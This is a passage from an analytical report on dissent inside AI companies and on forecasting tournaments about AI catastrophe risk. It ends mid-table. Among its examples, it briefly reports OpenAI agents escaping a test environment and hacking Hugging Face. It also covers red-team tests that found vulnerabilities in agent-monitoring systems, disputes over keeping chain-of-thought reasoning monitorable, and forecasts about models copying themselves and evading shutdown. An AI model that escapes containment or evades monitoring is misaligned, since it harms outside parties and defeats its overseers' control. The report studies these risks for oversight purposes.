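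Eight people known for their concern about AI safety had left OpenAI by the time of the article, including two it had fired over alleged leaks. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control AI more capable than humans, had voiced his dissent. He said he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team 20 percent of its computing power, but he said the team was struggling to get enough. If he was right, the leadership overruled him for commercial reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster, left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, and said he gave up equity to be free to criticise it.

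Kokotajlo's choice drew attention to OpenAI's exit terms. The news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause should not have existed. The company then released former employees from the promise.

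In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to create an anonymous route for taking concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

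Exit terms bind people who have left or are about to leave, so they mostly keep information from the public and governments. Executives may already have heard it. But the terms can also discourage current staff from speaking up, since they know they will have to sign similar terms when they leave if they want to keep their shares.

### Letters and a resignation in 2026

Two years later, far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026 in which employees of the main AI developers called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports more than 1,000 signers, 394 of whom worked at OpenAI. Signatures accumulate one after another, like the verdicts in a queue, so those 394 names are not 394 independent judgments. Someone who did not sign may have disagreed, been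 afraid or been busy.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". According to a New York Times report republished in the Irish Times, one colleague wrote in a staff group chat that Coxon had said what they had all been saying, and another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then said publicly that he saw a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke up.

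These employees had spoken openly with each other but kept quiet outside. Connor Leahy, whose organisation lobbies for AI regulation, said people had feared seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". If so, social pressure silenced them, though Leahy campaigns for the same cause and is not a neutral witness. They seem less likely to have feared that executives would disbelieve them, since Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had both warned of serious risks. Staff could, however, tell them how many employees wanted to slow down.

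A group chat is a poor guide to how many employees share a concern. People who join a chat about AI risk are likely to be worried already, so "we've all been saying" may not be true of the company as a whole. Group polarization can happen among dissenters as easily as in a boardroom. Managers could have found out what their staff thought by asking all of them the same question, privately, before the resignation made the subject unavoidable.

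There are signs that executives listened. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman quickly agreed. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its positions. Both explanations may be true, because staff and executives were watching the same incidents.

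Dissenters can be heard in this way without persuading anyone. Top AI researchers are so scarce that some earn hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep them. A company that gives way for fear of losing a researcher is responding to her market value, and would listen less to a less sought-after colleague with a better argument. In Solomon's terms, bargaining power is a non-empirical decision vector, which here happened to favour caution.

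### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. The company and the researchers agree on much of what happened beforehand but disagree about why they were fired.

All three had worked on keeping AI systems monitorable. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and researchers read them to catch misbehaviour. Some newer designs would leave less of this record. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation in the Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni argued for an agreement among companies not to build such systems. He posted an outside researcher's proposal in a channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, and discussed his own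 version with a board member and a senior executive.

OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and, in July, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, when it investigated the break-in. He said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra. While looking for the source, OpenAI's security staff asked three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A week later the company fired all three.

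| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | They followed the norms of the time; Korbak believes the reason was his warnings about monitoring |
| Explanation given | The company generally keeps employment matters private | They received no written explanation |
| Signal | Staff had no approval to use it, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
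| An executive's email, which Wang could open | The access itself was not the problem | She had asked for its removal, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |
| Leaking secrets | The company suspected them of passing design details to Greenblatt | They deny it, as does Greenblatt |

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models monitorable and set out clearly how staff may work with external safety groups.

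OpenAI replied the next day. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said the breach went beyond what the letter described, and that the company had highly critical debates about safety every day. They also agreed that preserving monitorability would require an industry-wide commitment.

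OpenAI has not said publicly which information the three mishandled. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the policies were clear, whether the three broke them, or whether their views affected the decision. Even if they did break a genuine rule, their views could still have played a part. The case resembles that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

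The three had plainly spoken up, and they had reached the top of the company. If they are right about the motive, OpenAI put what Janis described as direct pressure on dissenters, and other employees will conclude that dissent can get them fired. They may conclude much the same if OpenAI is right. An engineer who wants to tell an auditor about a fault, but doesn't know which conversation got her colleagues fired, has reason to say as little as possible. Clear rules on what staff may share would help in either case, and OpenAI could publish them without discussing the three.

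How far the fear has spread is uncertain. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties, but he is involved in the dispute and the colleagues who talk to him are not a random sample. OpenAI could check by comparing how many safety concerns staff raised in the months before and after October, or by commissioning an anonymous survey.

OpenAI has so far not used the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR, which was one of the researchers' fears. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. A METR employee ran the test with someone from Redwood Research, another non-profit, and they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI redacted some of the findings that METR could share.

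### Divisions in November

On 24 November the news site Axios reported on internal disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen people familiar with them. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff disagreed about whether to release the most capable models and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the safety problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

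The insiders' complaints point to different failures. Some thought their leaders underestimated the danger, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the Axios report, which could mean neglect or an honest difference of opinion. Others feared that executives would put profit before safety. That would mean commercial interests overruling safety concerns, but the fear is about what executives might do. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that Axios did not name these employees or include executives' response to the allegation about profit. We also can't tell from two dozen sources how many of their colleagues agree with them.

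Both companies have delayed work for safety or security reasons, at some cost. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had temporarily halted training of some systems and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring it up to its internal safety standards. Anthropic delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, and told Axios that it might slow down or hold back releases even at a commercial loss. These delays are evidence against the idea that revenue always comes first. However, the companies choose which delays to announce, and outsiders rarely learn of warnings that executives considered and set aside. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, so any bad news could lower its share price.

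### A survey of sixteen employees

Resignations and leaks show what the most worried or determined employees think. A survey can reach the others, and Anthropic has used one to help decide whether a model needed stricter safeguards.

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds, including one for AI systems that could do the company's own research. By early 2026, Claude models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests for this, so the tests could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey, whose most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software.

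Eleven people chose the lowest answer on offer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five did not. Anthropic could see who the five were and sent them direct messages. It then wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", and explained that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) objected in the first version of its review that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

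METR called the follow-up a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But the company went back only to people whose answers implied more risk, and this biases the result even if every conversation is friendly. Suppose four of the sixteen had misread the question, two overstating the risk and two understating it. Following up only the high answers corrects the overstatements and leaves the understatements. Asking all sixteen again would have given both kinds of mistake the same chance of being corrected.

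METR considered the answer options a more serious problem. Sixteen people who each saw a 40 percent chance would have ticked the same box as sixteen who saw a 1 percent chance, and the published sentence would have been the same. METR recommended letting people enter any percentage or adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also disliked the wording, because an employee could easily tell which answer the company expected. The survey's title named the safety level in question, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

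METR also wanted a larger sample. Anthropic can survey more people, and it questioned 132 engineers and researchers for a separate study of how they use Claude. But more respondents may add little here, because colleagues who use the same tools in the same company probably share many of their errors. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when they had taken 19 percent longer. A larger group with the same misperception would only be more confident. That misperception would lead people to overrate a model, so the staff may not have underestimated it, but it is a reason to doubt their answers in either direction.

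The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was dismayed that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey when it decided to release the model, though he agreed with the release and thought other companies' procedures were worse. METR also agreed with the conclusion. It judged the risk very low because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating research in a dangerous field. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it released the model.

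Anthropic could fix much of this by running the survey as a Delphi study and publishing the answers and reasons from every round. Had it done so, readers would have seen that five of sixteen people at first declined to choose the lowest answer, and why they changed their minds.

Anthropic has a way to put internal criticism in writing. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team writes a review of the company's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR received an unredacted draft of the team's assessment for its own 2025 review of that report. Unlike a simple sign-off, a written assessment records the reviewers' reasons, and sharing the draft lets an outsider compare what insiders first wrote with what the company published. However, the team still works for the company it is reviewing.

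After losing their jobs, Korbak and colleagues wrote their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they describe as responsible for safety oversight. Committees like these can pass dissent on to executives or filter it out. If a committee passes on only its recommendation, the executives learn what the majority thinks. Requiring it to attach any written objections, as Dang recommends for scientific reports, would also show them what the majority rejected.

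### Evaluators inside the building

Outside reviewers don't depend on the company for promotion. METR's reviews and tests have found faults that the companies had not published, including the miscounted survey answer. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise later found vulnerabilities at OpenAI.

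The company can still limit what a reviewer publishes. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could veto publication. A veto weakens even a favourable review, because readers can't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published. The problem was smaller in this case because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared, and because the published review was critical. METR says Anthropic made no redactions.

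The review also came too late to stop the decision it examined, though it could still improve the next one. METR began in March, after Opus 4.6 was in public use, and published in May. Its two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August report were also late, coming out on 20 October and 5 November.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters reported that both companies then sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

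| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, used by the biosecurity group SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third, used by METR | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second level |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are much better than those in the spring.

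According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks. The evaluators are less independent than those inspectors, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and, as far as the announced terms go, could choose others next time. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can also request an outside review of a risk report. When Mowshowitz discussed the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested one. Such a review would be a little further from the company's control.

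Even an evaluator whom nobody at the company could influence might share its assumptions, because evaluators and staff move between the same few organisations. Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which studies misalignment in AI models, before he joined OpenAI. Wang came from the UK government's AI Security Institute and Korbak from Anthropic, while Greenblatt has moved from Redwood Research to METR. Such careers give evaluators the knowledge to ask good questions and make it easier for insiders to trust them, but they also mean that an embedded evaluator's errors probably correlate with those of the staff she is checking. Anthropic is also bringing in Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty and SecureBio's biologists may add more variety, although Anthropic has so far given SecureBio much less access than it has given METR.

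Anthropic's terms exclude customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. The last exclusion matters most here, because the three researchers mainly worried that companies would adopt designs that make models harder to monitor. METR can test whether a model's written reasoning still reveals what it is doing, but it may not learn of a planned design change until a model with the new design exists.

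Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. METR has asked developers to go further and allow private interviews with staff, which would let employees report doubts without their managers knowing. After her dismissal, Wang said she was worried that OpenAI's employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

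## Does argument improve estimates of AI risk?

Staff at an AI company may be penalized for disagreeing with its leaders. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, created the opposite incentive by offering prizes for persuading other participants about the chances of human extinction. In 2023 it recruited people from opposite ends of the debate over AI and had them argue for eight weeks. Both times it recorded participants' views before and after they argued.

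### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI and the rest in biological, nuclear, climate or general long-term risks. One of its designers, the economist Ezra Karger, described its four stages in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

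1. Each participant forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's figures.
2. The organisers put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with other experts, and asked them to revise their forecasts.
3. They merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts worked together, and asked for another revision.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise a last time.

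Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words. As in Delphi and IDEA, they made private estimates first. But the second stage also resembles the polarization experiments, since people talked with others like themselves before they talked with the other side.

Tournament organisers normally pay forecasters for accuracy, but they can't do this for a question about 2100. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommends also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. The tournament used it alongside rewards for accurate short-run forecasts and useful explanations. To predict what the experts will say, a superforecaster has to understand how they reason, even if she thinks they are wrong. But the method tests knowledge of opinion, so if nearly everyone shares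 a mistaken assumption, the people who share it will score best.

The groups' median forecasts at the end were:

| | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% | 2% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in one year before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
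| Natural events such as asteroids cause human extinction by 2100 | 0.004% | almost the same |
| Date of advanced AI | 2046 | 2060 |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and discussion did little to narrow the gap. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports "minimal convergence of beliefs", and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

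Karger had wondered whether experts overestimate every small probability. They don't seem to, because the two groups gave nearly the same answer about natural disasters, where the geological record gives a base rate. The dates by which the groups expected advanced AI were also within fourteen years of each other. They disagreed mostly about what would happen once it existed, and whether regulation or technical work would keep it safe.

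The tournament did not show directly whether argument makes forecasts more accurate. The organisers could have tested this on its 45 shorter-run questions by comparing each person's first and last forecasts once the answers were known. But they spread people over so many questions that too few gave both an early and a late forecast, which Karger calls a flaw. The tournament also had no comparison group, since everyone went through the same four stages. The Good Judgment Project could credit its teams with a gain because it had assigned other volunteers to work alone.

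Some of the discussion was also poor. One participant, commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote that only about a third of his team took part in it, and that one member thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Others recalled online that by the time experts and superforecasters met, people were tired and nobody had to post. One commenter pointed to dropout rates of 51 percent among experts and 19 percent among superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and could not absorb them in a couple of months while debating a dozen other questions.

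### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute tested that objection in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For the study, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose eleven people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and eleven who thought it quite likely. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

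Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for a million years.

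| Median forecast | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The two medians moved only slightly towards each other, and even that may not have been due to argument. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because AI had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

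Rosenberg and colleagues think poor engagement explains little of the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's case well and people had spent between 25 and 100 hours on one subject. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that a thousand hours would have brought agreement. His point is fair, although no one has tried spending that much time, and the side that moved more had spent less than half as much time as the other side.

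### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their forecasts, most of which would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by then that a leading AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only 1.2 points, or about 5 percent.

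The figure is so small for a simple arithmetic reason. A consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to move her in a particular direction, because if she knew she would be more worried in 2030, she should be more worried now. Her current forecast must therefore equal the average of the forecasts she would hold after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is.

Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1 percent and a concerned forecaster puts it at 25 percent, a gap of 24.9 points. According to Karger, the sceptics gave METR's finding about a 1 percent chance, and would have raised their forecasts to about 1 percent if it occurred. On those figures, this sceptic's forecast would fall only to 0.09 percent if it did not occur. Suppose the concerned forecaster gives the finding a 50 percent chance, and would move to 27 percent if it occurred and 23 percent if it did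 not. The gap would widen to 26 points if the finding occurred, because the concerned forecaster would rise by more points than the sceptic, and would narrow to 22.9 points if it did not. If the chance of the finding is halfway between their two estimates, the expected gap is 23.7 points, 1.2 points smaller than the initial gap.

In this example the gap narrows only if the dangerous ability fails to appear, and even then most of the gap remains. Even a well-chosen question could not do much better. As the Forecasting Research Institute says in its summary, if a single question could greatly reduce the disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

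The concerned participants' most informative questions were mostly about whether methods for making AI systems safe would work, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways. Settling one side's doubts would often not persuade the other. Progress on most AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public argument, mattered little to either group.

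For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mainly take a peer's change of view as a sign that something surprising has come to light, and don't merely want to fit in. Deutsch and Gerard drew the same distinction in their work on conformity. If Rosenberg and colleagues are right, each person is behaving sensibly, but a group whose members all wait for one another to move can keep its view long after several of them have begun to doubt it.

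The institute has continued the search in a related project, *Conditional Trees*. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who came up with 75 questions whose answers would significantly change their views on AI risk.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups gave much closer estimates when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. The outcomes were extinction caused by AI, a halving of the human population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10, at any time in the next thousand years. The median sceptic put the chance of at least one at 30 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 percent.

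Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90 percent and the concerned at 88 percent. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with the concerned giving a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

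The sceptics' forecasts of a 30 percent risk over a thousand years and a 0.12 percent risk by 2100 can be consistent. Spread evenly, the 30 percent risk would come to about 2.7 percent by 2100, more than twenty times their figure. But the 0.12 percent covers only extinction or permanent collapse, and people who expect humans to stay in charge for four more centuries should put most of the danger later.

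The sceptics did not think AI was safe, and several said so. One remarked that a 1 percent risk was a high risk. Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that most of humanity would die. The gap between the two sides' estimates, 0.12 and 20 percent, therefore matters less to someone deciding whether to fund safety research than to someone deciding whether to halt AI development this decade.

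The participants discovered that they agreed, which is different from being persuaded. A well-designed questionnaire might have revealed this agreement without any debate, though it may have taken weeks of argument to see that the question to ask was about timing. The medians also come from eleven people on each side, forecasting about a thousand years ahead.

### Why so few people changed their minds

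In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't hold different estimates if they began with the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. The 22 participants knew fairly well what the other side thought, yet the two sides' final medians differed by a factor of about 170. Either they did not update as Bayes' rule requires, or they started from different priors, or they doubted that the other side was reasoning properly.

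Karger and colleagues favour the first explanation of what happened in the tournament. They suggest that participants were "boundedly rational", or subject to ordinary human limits on reasoning, and searched for evidence that confirmed their views because they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. Mercier and Sperber's account of biased reasoning predicts much the same. As evidence, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

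Both findings fit other explanations too. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable should make ordinary forecasts about the near future and extreme ones about the end of the century. People may misjudge others' views because they commonly overestimate how widely their own are shared, and this bias produces larger errors in people whose views are further from the typical one. Suppose the typical participant puts the risk at 1 percent, and everyone's guess at that figure is halfway between it and their own estimate. A believer at 30 percent would guess 15.5 percent, which is 14.5 points too high, and a sceptic at 0.1 percent would guess 0.55 percent, which is less than half a point too low.

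The 2023 collaboration suggests that the disagreement came more from different starting assumptions. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so a sudden end to humanity is improbable. The concerned participants reasoned from the history of species. Many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on new continents, so these participants thought people should expect trouble once AI is much more capable than humans.

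Forecasters with such different priors can respond to evidence in the same way without getting any closer. If both accept that a new finding is four times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, the sceptic moves from 0.1 percent to 0.4 percent and the concerned forecaster from 25 percent to 57 percent. Raising the sceptic to 25 percent would take evidence more than 300 times as likely in the dangerous world, and eight weeks of argument about publicly known facts rarely produces evidence that strong.

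The two sides also disagreed about how far to trust a long theoretical argument. The concerned were readier to rely on one, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. The sceptics have a point, because if catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of one half, its probability is only 3 percent. But people who agree that long chains of reasoning are fragile can still disagree about which outcome depends on the chain. A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the concerned participants began the account of their own position by saying that survival requires many things to go right. If it takes five successes, each 90 percent likely, the chance of catastrophe is 41 percent. The same reader observed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned view omitted this point, which somewhat weakens the claim that each side understood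 the other.

Other readers argued over whether the sceptics were right to be unmoved. One suggested that people concerned about AI risk relied on theory because they were predicting a break with the historical record, and that the record favours the sceptics. Another agreed that this was probably true, but replied that an argument which fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably a bad one. This reader added that superforecasters had little to lose by admitting to a risk of 2 or 3 percent, whereas safety researchers have a motive to believe they are right, because it would make them among the most important people in history.

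Both sides can reasonably distrust each other. If a sceptic believes that committed advocates would produce an impressive case for AI catastrophe whether or not it was true, hearing one gives her almost no information. The advocates' sincerity won't persuade her either if she thinks the field attracts people who already hold that view. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People worried about AI have an equally good reason to discount the superforecasters, who earned their title by predicting things such as elections, protests and the price of gold over a year or two. Karger says that most of what researchers know about forecasting comes from questions on which the right probability lies between 20 and 80 percent. That record doesn't show that a superforecaster can tell a risk of 0.1 percent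 from one of 5 percent.

Distrust of this sort is a reason to ignore how sure the other side is, but not to ignore claims that one can check for oneself. A person who reasonably discounts her opponents' views and one who is just being stubborn both finish with the forecast they started with, so we can't tell them apart by their final forecasts.

The lack of convergence counts against the fear that discussion makes people drift towards whatever they hear around them. The students in Zürich moved towards one another after seeing only numbers, while the forecasters kept disagreeing through months of argument. But the forecasters had plenty of allies in both studies, and in Asch's experiments a single ally was enough to reduce conformity sharply. They may have resisted their opponents while conforming to their allies. Nor does their persistence show that the discussion helped, since people would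 keep their views whether they were ignoring good arguments or seeing through bad ones.

### What the 2025 accuracy check found

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published that September, compares them with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about results on AI tests, and AI did better on all four than most people had expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

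| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results surprised the experts, and surprised the superforecasters more. The results are far from independent, because three of them measure the same language models and all four reflect faster AI progress than expected. It is therefore safer to treat them as a single surprise, which favours the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of between two and four. If they were independent, the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios.

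The experts' advantage also disappears on other subjects. Participants overestimated how quickly green technology would develop, and the experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts may therefore have expected faster change in their own fields, whatever those were, and happened to be right about AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

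Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than belonging to either group did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which would put it ahead of roughly five participants in six if the scores follow a bell curve. It still did not beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. Individual forecasters could not beat that formula or one that assumed nothing would change. Both formulas were hard to beat, partly because many of the questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. The median's advantage over individuals favours averaging, but it doesn't show what the debate contributed. The institute was measuring the gain from pooling forecasts, not from discussion.

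The institute tested whether the short-run scores could help decide whom to believe about extinction, and found that accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on any of the long-run risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. With 38 questions and small differences in skill, the test could easily have missed a modest link, so the safest reading is that neither camp has yet shown itself to be more accurate.

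Even a stronger correlation would have settled little. Accurately predicting test scores three years ahead is useful evidence that a forecaster can judge how fast AI will improve, but the sceptics and the concerned in the 2023 study largely agreed about that pace. They disagreed about what goals very capable systems would have, how hard it is to kill everyone and how well governments would respond, and none of the 38 questions tested those judgments.

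Time will not settle the matter either. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to compare the estimates. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who put the risk of extinction by AI at 3 percent will have given that outcome a probability of 97 percent, and someone who said 0.38 percent will have given it 99.62 percent. Survival would favour the second estimate by a factor of only 1.03. For the 20 percent and 0.12 percent estimates in the adversarial collaboration, the factor would be only 1.25.

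More of the answers will arrive in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and its experts at 9 percent. Most of the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration resolve in the same year, and the participants have already written down how the answers should change their forecasts. Checking whether they follow through could separate reasonable distrust from stubbornness. If a sceptic said that a warning from METR would raise her forecast from 0.1 to 1 percent, raising it after the warning would show that she had been waiting for evidence she could trust, while staying at 0.1 would show that she had been defending a position.

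Researchers could start earlier by collecting new forecasts from the same 22 people. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would affect them more than theory. The break-in at Hugging Face falls short of AI agents copying themselves and evading shutdown, but new forecasts would show whether either side thinks it counts as such a demonstration.

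## What a pooled probability of AI catastrophe keeps and hides

After eight weeks of argument, the sceptics were at 0.12 percent and the worried experts at 20 percent, so anyone who wants a single figure from them has to use a formula. Defenders of aggregation say this has an advantage, because nobody has to give way. If one expert writes 30 percent, the organisers include it whether or not her colleagues agree. Critics reply that a reader who sees only "5 percent" can't tell that anyone wrote 30. The sealed estimates preserve the disagreement, but how much of it reaches the reader depends on the pooling rule and on what the organisers publish beside the result.

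### Four answers from the same five forecasts

Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent. The table shows the pooled probability under four pooling rules, and how it changes if the least or the most worried expert takes a more extreme view.

| Rule | Original forecasts | Lowest is one in a million | Highest is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
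| Mean | 15.2% | 15.2% | 23.2% |
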